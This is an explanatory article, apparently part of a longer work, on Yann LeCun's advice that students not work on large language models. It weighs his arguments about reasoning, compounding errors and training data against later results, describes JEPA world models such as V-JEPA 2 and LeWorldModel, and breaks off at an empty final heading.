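# Yann LeCun's 2024 advice that students should not work on large language models

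## What did LeCun advise, and to whom?

In May 2024 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT. He said so on stage at VivaTech, a yearly technology conference in Paris, and wrote much the same on the social network X. His reasons were that large companies were already handling the work and that LLMs do not lead to human-level intelligence.

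The advice drew attention partly because of who gave it. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for research on deep learning, as Google's James Manyika noted when introducing his conversation with LeCun for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. LLMs depend on deep learning, which is the training of neural networks with many layers. LeCun joined Facebook, now Meta, in December 2013 and kept a part-time professorship at New York University, according to Facebook AI's biography of him. He founded FAIR, the company's fundamental AI research laboratory. He left Meta around the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, a company that pursues the alternative he recommends.

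An LLM is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next token, which is roughly a word or part of one. It writes by predicting one token, adding it to the text so far and predicting again. LeCun told the VivaTech audience that such a network typically trains on 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which a person would need perhaps 100,000 years to read. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems.

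Some companies keep their models' trained parameters private, but others, including Meta with its Llama models, have released open-weight models, which outsiders can download, run, inspect and modify. A university group can therefore study a model it could not afford to train. Interpretability research, for example, explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations.

### The VivaTech session

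The interviewer at VivaTech asked LeCun whether LLMs were a path towards recreating human intelligence. In the transcript of the session, *Open Science*, he compared AI's progress to a journey along a highway. He said the field had been heading towards human-level intelligence or beyond for sixty or seventy years, and that branches had left the road along the way, leading to classical computer science, computer vision and speech recognition. These all had practical importance, but none was the main road. He saw LLMs as "another one of those off-ramps". They were very useful and an industry was forming around them, but they did not help anyone get further along the highway.

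LeCun said that he tells PhD students "interested in AI research for the next generation AI systems", "do not work on LLM." He said there was no point because the work was "in the hands of product divisions in large companies" and "there's nothing you can bring to that table." He advised them to work instead on systems that lift the limitations of LLMs.

That transcript is automatic and undated, but press reports from 2024 support it. Alex Banks, in the newsletter *Sunday Signal*, places both the off-ramp remark and the advice to PhD students at VivaTech 2024. VentureBeat covered the talk the same day and printed nearly the same sentences, but with "large companies" in place of "product divisions in large companies". The omission matters a little because a product division builds and ships models, while the shorter phrase could cover anything anyone does with an LLM.

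LeCun's post on X addressed a wider audience than his speech and gave a milder reason. The Decoder's *Meta's LeCun says students interested in next-gen AI shouldn't bother with LLMs* quotes him as addressing any "student interested in building the next generation of AI systems", while on stage he had spoken of PhD students and research. In The Decoder's account, he called LLMs useful "despite their limitations" and thought that big companies were already putting in enough effort, which would make a student's contribution superfluous rather than impossible, as he had called it on stage.

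In both versions, the advice is for people who want to build the next generation of AI systems, by which LeCun meant systems that understand the physical world, have persistent memory, reason and plan. Some coverage soon dropped this condition. VentureBeat's opening line had him addressing "the next generation of developers", applying the phrase to people instead of AI systems. Analytics India Magazine's headline, *Yann LeCun Advices Students Getting Into AI Space to ‘Not Work on LLMs’*, extended the advice to anyone entering the field. The article itself kept the condition, but combined the post and the speech into one quotation and attributed all of it to the conference.

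### Two claims behind the advice

LeCun's sentence combines a claim about institutions, that students cannot compete with large companies, with a claim about science, that LLMs are the wrong route to human-level AI. Either could be true without the other. If LLMs were the right route but companies controlled the work, a student might sensibly join a company rather than leave the subject. Students might also be able to improve LLMs even if they were the wrong route, and that work would be worth doing for anyone with a goal other than human-level AI. LeCun's condition does not cover students who want to understand existing models or make them safer.

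LeCun gave the audience examples of outsiders contributing to LLMs. He praised a project in India to fine-tune Llama (train it further on new data) to handle all 22 of the country's official languages. He described Kera Health, a startup founded by a former FAIR colleague in Senegal, which fine-tunes open models to give people medical information in French, Wolof and other languages. He said tens of thousands of models had been derived from Llama 3. These examples are inconsistent with a literal reading of "nothing you can bring", but they are consistent with a narrower reading, also supported by the condition, that he meant research that moves AI towards its next generation.

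LeCun's mention of product divisions reflected a recent reorganisation at Meta, which he described first when the interviewer pressed him on why LLMs were an off-ramp. Early in 2023 Meta had created a product division called GenAI, which builds Llama, the Meta AI assistant and tools for generating images and video. Sixty or 70 people transferred from FAIR to form its core engineering team, and Meta then hired many more. LeCun said the move allowed FAIR to refocus on longer-term research. He said some of that research might go into later versions of Llama, but FAIR itself now focused on the next generation.

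So LeCun recommended to students the same division of labour he had at work, with LLMs for the product teams and new architectures for the researchers. This is thin evidence about the whole field, since it describes one company. The division was also less tidy than he made it sound. His slides from a Harvard lecture that March (LeCun, 2024) list LLMs that can reason and plan among the "things we are working on". In one design on the list, a system plans in an abstract representation and then uses an LLM to put the result into words.

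The separation did not last. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun said in 2026 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had created a new unit in 2025 to bridge FAIR and the Llama organisation, and that FAIR was then drawn into the unit's short-term goals. Talk of restricting publications added to his reasons for leaving. Still, in Unsupervised Learning's podcast interview *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* (2026), he maintained that he had had no technical influence on Llama.

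### First reactions

Many of the replies on X asked what LeCun meant by next-generation AI. He had given no specific examples there, so users suggested their own, with little agreement. The suggestions VentureBeat selected ranged from energy-based models, which LeCun does favour, to small language models and custom fine-tuning, which is still work on LLMs. He had been much more specific in the talk, where he spent several minutes on systems that learn from video and plan with a model of the world, but people who read only the two-sentence post would not have known that.

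Other replies disputed the advice. Some argued that this was the best time for students to take up LLMs, because people had "barely tapped" the applications and still had much to learn about prompting, accessibility and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). One observer noted that Hinton, LeCun's fellow laureate, had recently advised committing fully to LLMs.

Some users also suspected that LeCun was trying to stifle competition, since Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, was building LLMs on a large scale. One wrote that hearing the head of AI at a big company say "don't try and compete" made them want to compete. LeCun replied that he was working on next-generation systems himself, not LLMs: "So technically, I'm telling you 'compete with me'". He then softened this to an invitation to work on the same thing as him, "the more the merrier".

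The reply addresses his personal motive better than Meta's. Meta built LLMs, so it might still have gained if talented people avoided working on them, whatever its chief scientist was researching. But PhD students were hardly a commercial threat to Meta, which was then giving away Llama's parameters. The Decoder suggested a more ordinary motive, that LeCun was promoting his own line of research. He plainly was, and a research programme benefits from having more people in it. That is a reason to examine his arguments closely, but it does not affect whether they are right.

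### How the wording changed

In his Harvard slides, from two months before VivaTech, LeCun lists four recommendations to researchers, each beginning with "Abandon". He advises them to give up generative models, probabilistic models, contrastive methods and, for most purposes, reinforcement learning. The list does not include avoiding LLMs.

In February 2025, at a conference on AI, science and society near Paris, LeCun told an audience of decision makers, scientists and PhD students, "If you are interested in human-level AI, don't work on LLMs!" HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?* reports the line alongside his call to abandon generative models and reinforcement learning. He used it again on a slide at New York University's Center for Data Science on 10 September 2025, before an audience that PPC Land describes as students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty.

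The newer line is easier to remember than the 2024 advice, and it makes a different argument. It replaces "next generation AI systems" with "human-level AI" as the condition, which narrows the group he is addressing, since a person can want better AI without aiming for human-level AI. It also no longer mentions the large companies. The argument now rests only on the scientific claim that LLMs will not reach human-level AI, so evidence that they can would refute it, but evidence that students can do good work on LLMs would not.

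Discussions of this advice often mention LeCun's interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, a post on a linguistics blog at the University of Pennsylvania, says LeCun emphasises his reasons for the advice in that interview, which it dates to May 2025. But the transcript of the episode, Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?*, is dated 19 March 2025. In it, LeCun says that scaling up LLMs will not by itself produce human-level AI. He warns investors who have backed companies on the promise that it would, but he gives students no advice.

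Two of his remarks in the interview count against the claim that outsiders have nothing to contribute. He said the first Llama came from a FAIR team of 12 people in Paris. He also credited DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, with showing that a small team given a lot of freedom can find ideas for LLMs that nobody else has had. Both teams had a company's computers, which most students do not. But by his account, ideas were the scarce resource, and he insisted that nobody has a monopoly on them.

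In a July 2025 session summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), LeCun also explained that LLMs are useful tools and a dead end only for someone whose goal is human-level AI or beyond. He kept to this view after leaving Meta. In the Unsupervised Learning interview of May 2026, which closes with advice for PhD students, he again described LLMs as useful products that do not lead to human-level intelligence. At VivaTech in June 2026, French Tech Journal reports, he granted that LLMs were superhuman at translation and some coding, but still saw no path through them to human-level intelligence. By then he was also complaining that the large companies poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk trying anything else. He had told students in 2024 that the companies left them no room on LLMs, and this later complaint gives them a reason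 to expect room outside LLMs.

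## Are LLMs the wrong road to human-level AI?

LeCun has kept repeating the scientific half of his advice, that LLMs do not lead to human-level intelligence. In early 2024 he gave three arguments for it: LLMs lack abilities that intelligence requires, their errors accumulate as they generate text, and text carries too little information about the world. Since then, the argument about errors has held up worst, and what he said about the physical world has held up best.

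### Four missing abilities

LeCun wants next-generation systems to have four abilities he considers essential to any intelligence: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. In early 2024, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that LLMs had none of them, or had them only "in a very primitive way". He gave the Financial Times much the same list that May.

LeCun's argument about reasoning was that an LLM spends the same amount of computation on every token, so the computation behind an answer depends on the answer's length, however hard the question. A person thinks longer about a harder problem. LeCun compared the way LLMs work to what psychologists call System 1, the automatic thinking of an experienced driver, and said they had no System 2, the slow and deliberate kind. But it follows from his description that a model spends more computation on an answer if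 it writes pages of working first, and developers have since trained models to do this.

LeCun's usual example of hierarchical planning is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. The traveller splits the goal into getting to the airport and catching a plane, then splits getting to the airport into reaching the street and hailing a taxi, and so on down to standing up from a chair. He granted that an LLM could produce the upper levels of such a plan if its training had covered similar trips, but not the lower ones, because nobody can put into words what each muscle does when a person stands up. He also said that nobody knew how to train any AI system to learn the right levels for itself. LeCun's own designs therefore lacked this ability too in 2024, and its absence counted against LLMs only if some other approach was closer to having it.

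Memory is harder to judge. An LLM's parameters stay fixed while people use it, and it works from the text in its context window. Developers get around this by saving notes outside the network and feeding them back in later. Whether that counts as persistent memory depends largely on the definition.

### Compounding errors

LeCun made his most sweeping claim in *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), the slides for his Harvard lecture: "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed." Autoregressive is the technical word for writing one token at a time. Suppose each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

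P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01, that is about 37% for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.004% for one of 1,000. LeCun wrote on the slide that the problem was not fixable "without a major redesign".

The algebra is right, but it needs two assumptions. One is that errors are independent of each other, which LeCun himself called "a very strong assumption" on the podcast. Suppose instead that 5% of questions are too hard for a model, and that it gets one token in five wrong on those and none wrong on the rest. Its average error rate is still 0.01, but it answers 95% of questions correctly even when answers are 1,000 tokens long, because all its errors are in the other 5%.

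The formula also assumes that a model never repairs an error, but a model that writes out its working can go back and correct a bad step. Suppose, using invented numbers, that at each step work that is on track goes wrong with probability 0.01, and work that has gone wrong recovers with probability 0.2. In the long run, errors and recoveries balance when the share of steps on track, s, satisfies 0.01s = 0.2(1 − s). So s settles at 0.2/0.21, or about 95%, however long the answer gets.

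These numbers are illustrations, and real repair rates will be much lower wherever a model has no way to detect its mistakes. Undetected errors do accumulate, so LeCun's argument still holds where errors go unchecked, but that is true of any system that works in many steps.

LLMs are now used in ways the formula does not describe. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, worked with its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Even at one token per line and one error per million tokens, the formula would give the proof about a one in 24 million chance of being correct. But the formula assumes a single pass with no corrections, while Alpöge and Claude had months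 to work and software that could reject a bad step.

### What a child sees

LeCun's third argument compares an LLM's training text with what a small child sees. His 2024 slides give these figures:

- **LLM:** 10^13 tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^13 bytes
- **Child of four:** 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second = 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

The child takes in about 58 times as much data as the LLM, which LeCun rounds to 50. On these figures, a child passes the LLM's total in under 300 hours.

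LeCun has since changed the inputs to this comparison. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (IT之家, 2026) reports an interview in which he counts 20 to 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each and rounds the total up to 100 terabytes. He also puts the optic nerve at 2 megabytes per second, down from 20 in the slides. This reduces the child's total to about 115 terabytes, roughly equal to the text total. He still concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, which suggests that his conclusion never depended on the earlier fiftyfold gap.

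Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, had already questioned whether bytes were the right measure. He said that language is compressed, so a byte of text may hold far more knowledge than a byte of vision, where each moment looks much like the last. LeCun agreed that language is compressed but said this was a disadvantage of text. Self-supervised learning trains a model to predict hidden parts of its input, which is possible only if the visible parts contain clues to the hidden ones. More redundant data therefore has more structure for a model to learn.

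That is a fair point about learning, but it gives up the comparison of quantities. It also fits awkwardly with LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), in which LeCun says he had expected self-supervised learning to succeed on video but found it much harder there than on text. His explanation is that a vocabulary is finite, so a model can give every possible next token a probability, while nobody knows how to do that for every possible next frame of a video. For example, a camera panning across a room will reveal a carpet whose texture no model could have predicted. This argument about continuous data is better than the one about bytes, and it underlies the research he now recommends.

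Fridman also suggested that text implicitly contains everyday physics, so a model could work out gravity from enough jokes about dropped cups. LeCun replied that people rarely write down what everyone already knows, so most of what babies learn by watching is never written down. Neither could settle the point by argument. People born blind grow up intelligent without any of the visual data in LeCun's calculation, though he said that touch has a similar bandwidth to vision. He also accepted that the reality in which an intelligence is grounded "could be simulated". An LLM that writes programs, runs them and sees them fail gets feedback from at least a small environment.

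### Results in mathematics and paid work

In the 2024 slides, LeCun listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things LLMs are not good for, along with using tools such as calculators and search engines. The slides also include a sample request to Meta's image generator for a picture of a Harvard mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an intelligent robot.

Alpöge's proof came at the end of a year in which AI produced several other major results. De Toffoli and Duede recount in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős in May 2026, and that OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics in September. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central conjecture of computer science that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential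 time to solve. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof. In December, an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Its five-page paper constructs a counterexample, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) from Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

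Critics have questioned what these results mean. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) points out that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and argues that current AI could not have done it alone. That may be right about the Riemann hypothesis, but it does not apply to 3-SAT. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a Claude model found the core algorithm of a separate refutation with no human input. De Toffoli and Duede object that a proof should give people insight, and that these do not. Their objection is about the purpose of mathematics, since a system can reason its way to a true theorem without giving its readers insight.

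Paid work tests planning more directly than mathematics does. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The model still falls short on most projects, but completing one requires breaking it into parts and keeping them consistent. A system that "certainly can't plan", as LeCun said of LLMs in 2024, should not be able to do that on so many projects.

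### Results in the physical world

The evidence from perception favours him more. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors. Extra reasoning helped a good deal on text but far less on these questions. This is roughly what LeCun would expect, since written reasoning cannot recover a detail that the model never took in. But the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, which fits poorly with his remark, in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, that LLMs are "completely useless, essentially" on real signals such as video and industrial sensors. Answering questions about pictures is, however, an easier test than running a factory from its sensors.

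Robots remain his best example. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, while robots still struggle with housework that a 10-year-old can do without training (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*). He made the same comparison in his 2024 slides, using the task of clearing the dinner table, so by his account two and a half years of progress in LLMs had not closed the gap.

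LeCun also regularly points out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, yet there is still no level 5 vehicle, meaning one that can drive itself anywhere and in any conditions. Level 5 is a high standard, and cars can be useful without meeting it. When LeCun spoke at VivaTech, Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in driverless cars, though only within set areas of a few cities. But those cars needed vastly more practice than any teenager, which is the part of the comparison that matters most to LeCun.

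Physical skills such as housework and driving are hard for AI of every kind. No world model has produced a household robot or a level 5 self-driving car either, so the difficulty of these tasks doesn't show that LLMs are a worse route to physical skill than the alternatives.

### Has LeCun narrowed his claim?

LeCun responds to the results in mathematics by saying that LLMs do well where the reasoning is done in language or symbols. *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, Video Highlight's automatic summary of his May 2026 podcast interview, gives mathematics as his example and adds that LLMs struggle with its creative side. In October he said that current AI merely replays what humanity already knows, except in mathematics and software development, as 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

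This claim is narrower than the one he made in 2024, when he said that LLMs "can't really reason" and named mathematics as a weakness. He now makes an exception for two of the most demanding kinds of reasoning that people do. His new position is still partly consistent with his old one, because even in 2024 he liked to cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers find chess and integrals easy and everyday movement hard. That observation could have led him to predict success in mathematics, but he did not predict it for LLMs. His remark about creativity also soon looked outdated, because the counterexample to the invariant subspace problem came seven months after the interview.

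LeCun says in IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) that mathematics and code are exceptions because they involve predictable sequences, while most information in the real world is much harder to predict. But a proof that eluded experts for decades is hardly predictable in any ordinary sense. Another explanation is that a computer can check the result. LeCun himself says in *Learning Abstractions* that developers can run a program or verify a proof, and so have a system rate its own output.

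If LLMs succeed in mathematics and code because both are made of symbols, they should stall on tasks that go beyond language. If the reason is that answers can be checked, they should keep improving wherever someone can build a reliable test, which could include simulated machines. The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index fits neither explanation well, since a client's commission has no proof checker and much of the work is neither mathematics nor code.

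### Are the new systems still LLMs?

The systems behind these results differ from the LLMs of early 2024. Developers now give them tools and train them heavily by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. LeCun could say that he wasn't talking about such systems, and he comes close to saying so in *Learning Abstractions*. He says there that a pure LLM does no search, and that models that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best are "no longer pure LLMs". He considers even this a primitive kind of search, because it works through strings of tokens when it should work in a more abstract space.

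He can rely on that distinction only to a limited extent, because he plainly meant his criticism to cover reasoning models too. On the podcast The Information Bottleneck in December 2025, he described the whole industry programme, including synthetic data, large numbers of human trainers and new variations on reinforcement learning, and said, "It's just never going to work." In February 2025, he had called on researchers to abandon reinforcement learning, which HEC Paris noted was already central to the reasoning models o1, from OpenAI, and R1, from DeepSeek.

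Distinguishing reasoning models from LLMs would also weaken his advice. Students could then work on reasoning models without going against it, and "do not work on LLM" would rule out very little of what the large companies do. It is more natural to count reasoning models as LLMs, since they still predict one token at a time. If they are LLMs, the mathematical results refute what he said about reasoning in 2024. Those results don't show whether the same systems can learn to handle the physical world, which his definition of human-level intelligence also requires.

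### His forecasts

LeCun has put dates on several of his expectations.

| When he said it | What he expected | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Many systems will plan their answers, using a design "extremely different" from an LLM's | "The next few years" |
| May 2024 | Perhaps nobody sensible will still be using LLMs | May 2029 |
| April 2026 | At best, people may be convinced that AI is on a good path to human intelligence, without having reached it | April 2031 |
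| May 2026 | Industry will recognise that the paradigm is shifting away from LLMs | Early 2027 |
| May 2026 | A general method will exist for training hierarchical world models | May 2027 |
| June 2026 | LLMs will be largely obsolete | June 2031 |

The earliest of these predictions, from the Fridman interview, is half right so far. Systems that work through a problem before answering arrived within months, but they were LLMs with further training, and the different design LeCun expected has not yet replaced them.

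The forecast about industry, which appears in Unsupervised Learning's description of the May 2026 interview, is the next to reach its deadline. That deadline is weeks away, and LLMs are still producing the most striking results in the field, and the leading companies are still building them. But the forecast is worded loosely enough that people could dispute whether it came true. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors have put $1 billion into LeCun's own company, and he could fairly count that as recognition by some people.

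In 2024 LeCun predicted the end of LLMs within five years, and in 2026 he again predicted it within five years, moving the date from 2029 to 2031. Mark, in *The AI Revolution Is Already Obsolete, Says Yann LeCun*, reports a more careful forecast from LeCun's time at Meta, that LLMs will stop being the foundation of AI. That could come true even if people still use LLMs every day, perhaps as the part of a larger system that puts its conclusions into words.

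LeCun's April forecast to Brown University (2026) is much more modest about his own approach. He added that the task was "almost certainly much harder than we think". So he expects LLMs to be largely obsolete by about the time researchers can first be confident they have found the right approach. For both predictions to be right, world models would have to replace LLMs in everyday use well before they reached human-level intelligence.

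## What does LeCun want students to build instead?

LeCun set out his alternative in the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). It centres on a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a proposed action. In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, 蒋 (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that people carry a small model of reality in their heads and try out actions on it before taking them.

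*Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) summarises the whole design. A perception module estimates the state of the world, an actor proposes sequences of actions, the world model predicts the outcome of each, and a cost module scores the outcomes. The system takes the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. A short-term memory stores past states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task. LeCun calls this design objective-driven AI.

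### Why not predict pixels?

LeCun's group at FAIR spent about ten years trying the obvious way to train a world model, which is to have it predict the next frame of a video, much as an LLM predicts the next token. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*, he calls the attempt "a complete failure" as a way of learning useful representations of images and video.

Part of the difficulty is that a network trained to give one answer with the least squared error will predict the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll to position −1 or +1. Predicting 0 gives an average squared error of 1, while predicting either real outcome gives 2, so the network learns to predict 0, where the ball never ends up. In a video, averaging every uncertain pixel this way produces a blur.

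Much of that uncertain detail is also irrelevant. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. A robot following a moving object can ignore the grass.

LeCun's solution is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract representation of the target and not the target itself. Training works like this:

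1. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns the visible input x into a representation, a list of numbers written Enc(x).
2. An encoder also turns the target y, such as the next frame, into Enc(y).
3. A predictor network estimates Enc(y) from Enc(x). In a world model, it also receives the proposed action.
4. Training adjusts the networks to reduce the squared distance between the prediction and the target:

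loss = ‖Pred(Enc(x)) − Enc(y)‖²

In the ball example, an encoder could record only how far the ball moved. The distance is 1 in either case, so the predictor could get it exactly right. For cases where the direction matters, the 2022 design gives the predictor an extra input, called a latent variable, to represent information about the outcome that x doesn't provide. The two systems described below, V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel, don't have one, so they would still tend to predict a compromise between two outcomes when the difference matters.

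### Representation collapse

A useless network can get a perfect score on this loss, a failure called representation collapse. If the encoder gives the same output c for every input, the predictor only has to output c as well, and the loss is ‖c − c‖² = 0. A network that predicts pixels can't reach zero loss this way, because training doesn't change its targets.

V-JEPA 2 avoids collapse by using a second copy of the encoder to produce the targets. The copy's parameters are a running average of the main encoder's, so they change only a little at each step. Training adjusts the main encoder and the predictor to reduce the absolute distance between predictions and targets, but it never adjusts the targets directly to make them easier to match. An encoder that gave the same output for every input would still score perfectly, but in practice training doesn't produce one. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues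 (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that theorists have only a limited understanding of why, since the procedure does not generally minimise any well-defined loss.

Balestriero and LeCun's *LeJEPA* (2025) introduced a more direct remedy, a penalty called SIGReg that pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with the same spread in every direction. Checking this in hundreds of dimensions is hard, so SIGReg picks random directions and compares the representations along each one with a standard bell curve. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, two distributions that match along every direction are identical. A constant encoder maps every input to the same point, which is very different from a bell curve along any direction, so it gets a large penalty.

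*Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) applies the method to molecules. The researchers skip the usual gentle start to training because, in their experience, it lets the representation collapse before SIGReg takes effect.

SIGReg itself may not last. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, show that in practice it does not produce the Gaussian it is designed to produce, and argue that this Gaussian is the wrong target. In such a Gaussian, a representation's length is independent of its direction, but the other term in LeJEPA's loss makes them depend on each other. Their looser penalty, PolarReg, matched LeJEPA's accuracy on a standard image collection in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data.

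### Planning with a world model

Suppose a robot stands at position 0 on a line and wants to reach position 2 in two moves, each either +1 or −1. Its world model predicts the result of each possible sequence:

| Moves | Predicted position | Squared distance from goal |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 2 | 0 |
| +1, −1 | 0 | 4 |
| −1, +1 | 0 | 4 |
| −1, −1 | −2 | 16 |

The robot chooses the first sequence, makes one move, checks where it is and plans again. If its wheels slipped and it is still at 0, the new plan starts from 0, not the predicted position of 1. A JEPA can do the same with pictures. The encoder turns a photograph of the goal into a representation, and the planner looks for actions whose predicted result is closest to that representation.

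Listing every sequence soon becomes impossible, since 20 moves of this kind already allow more than a million. LeWorldModel therefore tries 300 random sequences, keeps the best 30, draws 300 more that resemble them, and repeats this up to 30 times. V-JEPA 2 uses the same method.

Each prediction builds on the previous one, so errors accumulate over a long plan. LeCun made the same complaint about LLMs, and Assran and colleagues and Maes and colleagues both list it as a limit of their own systems. Their systems compensate by observing the world and replanning, much as an LLM agent can run its program and fix whatever fails.

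### V-JEPA 2 on real robots

Assran and colleagues, almost all of them at Meta, released V-JEPA 2 in June 2025. They first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the model predict representations of those parts. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with a record of its movements. This data had no labels for the task or for whether the robot succeeded.

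They tested the system on arms of the same type in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. They compared it with Octo, which learns to imitate recorded robot movements. Octo had trained on over a million recorded movements before they fine-tuned it on the same robot collection. The success rates below are averages over 20 trials, ten in each laboratory.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
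|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for so little robot data, but the samples are small. V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing the cup than at grasping it alone, even though the longer task includes grasping. That could be chance, or the extra guidance the researchers gave on the longer task could explain it.

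The researchers gave the system three photographs for each pick-and-place trial: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The system switched from one goal to the next after a fixed number of steps. So people did the higher-level planning, which LeCun says no AI system has learned to do for itself. His 2022 paper proposes stacking JEPAs for this purpose, with the higher ones making longer-term and less detailed predictions, but V-JEPA 2 has only one level.

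The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well throughout. The model has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move, and the robot's base is often out of view.

### LeWorldModel on a single GPU

V-JEPA 2 has 29 authors, and by their figures, training its largest version took the equivalent of roughly seven years on one GPU, the type of chip used to train neural networks. LeWorldModel, from March 2026, has five authors, including LeCun. Its model has 15 million parameters and trains on a single GPU in a few hours. The loss adds SIGReg to the prediction error, which leaves only one setting to tune.

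Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks: steering a dot through a door into another room (Two-Room), moving a two-jointed arm into position (Reacher), pushing a T-shaped block into place (Push-T), and moving a cube with a robot arm (OGBench-Cube). The main baselines were two other JEPAs, PLDM and DINO-WM. PLDM is also trained from scratch, but its loss has seven terms. DINO-WM uses an encoder already trained on about 124 million images. The other baselines were one imitation method and two reinforcement learning methods.

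LeWorldModel beat both JEPAs on Push-T and Reacher. DINO-WM did slightly better on the cube task, but LeWorldModel planned up to 48 times faster, in under a second. LeWorldModel also passed a simple test of physical understanding. Its prediction error jumped when an object teleported, but didn't rise significantly when an object changed colour.

Surprisingly, LeWorldModel lost to both rivals on Two-Room, the easiest task. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg forces a many-dimensional bell curve onto data that vary in very few dimensions, which could leave the representation less well structured. But they found that the dot's position was as easy to read from LeWorldModel's representations as from PLDM's, and they suggest elsewhere that the predictor or the planner may be the cause. A student with one GPU could try to find out which explanation is right.

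The tests were far from household robotics, with goals only 25 time steps ahead. The system also needs recordings that cover the situations it will encounter, with every action labelled. A follow-up, *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026), appeared within three months.

### The generative rivals

Other researchers still build world models that generate what they predict, and these have improved a lot since LeCun declared the approach a failure. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a model that produces up to a minute of high-resolution video while keeping the scene consistent in three dimensions. Atlas uses diffusion, a technique that draws one possible outcome at random instead of averaging them all. In the ball example, it would show the ball at −1 or at +1, so the argument about blur does not apply. The argument about wasted effort still applies, because Atlas has to generate details like the grass.

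Assran and colleagues compared the two approaches in one of their labs. They fine-tuned Cosmos, Nvidia's video generation model, on robot data and had it plan the same way as V-JEPA 2. Cosmos reached a target position in 80% of trials and grasped a box in 20%, the same rate as V-JEPA 2 for the box, but it never grasped a cup or picked up and placed anything. It took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds and considered ten times as many candidates.

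This is good evidence that planning with representations takes less computation, but weaker evidence that generative models cannot control robots, because a team with a competing system ran the test and knew of no earlier attempt to use Cosmos this way. Maes and colleagues also cite several generative models that successfully help agents learn in simulated versions of Minecraft and other games.

蒋 reports a more basic doubt from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who says the term "world model" has come to stand for everything that current AI lacks. Nobody has established what such a model needs to represent, or whether a good internal model of physical reality would produce general intelligence. The robot results don't address this, since a system can place a cup correctly without understanding much else.

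### Is there room for students?

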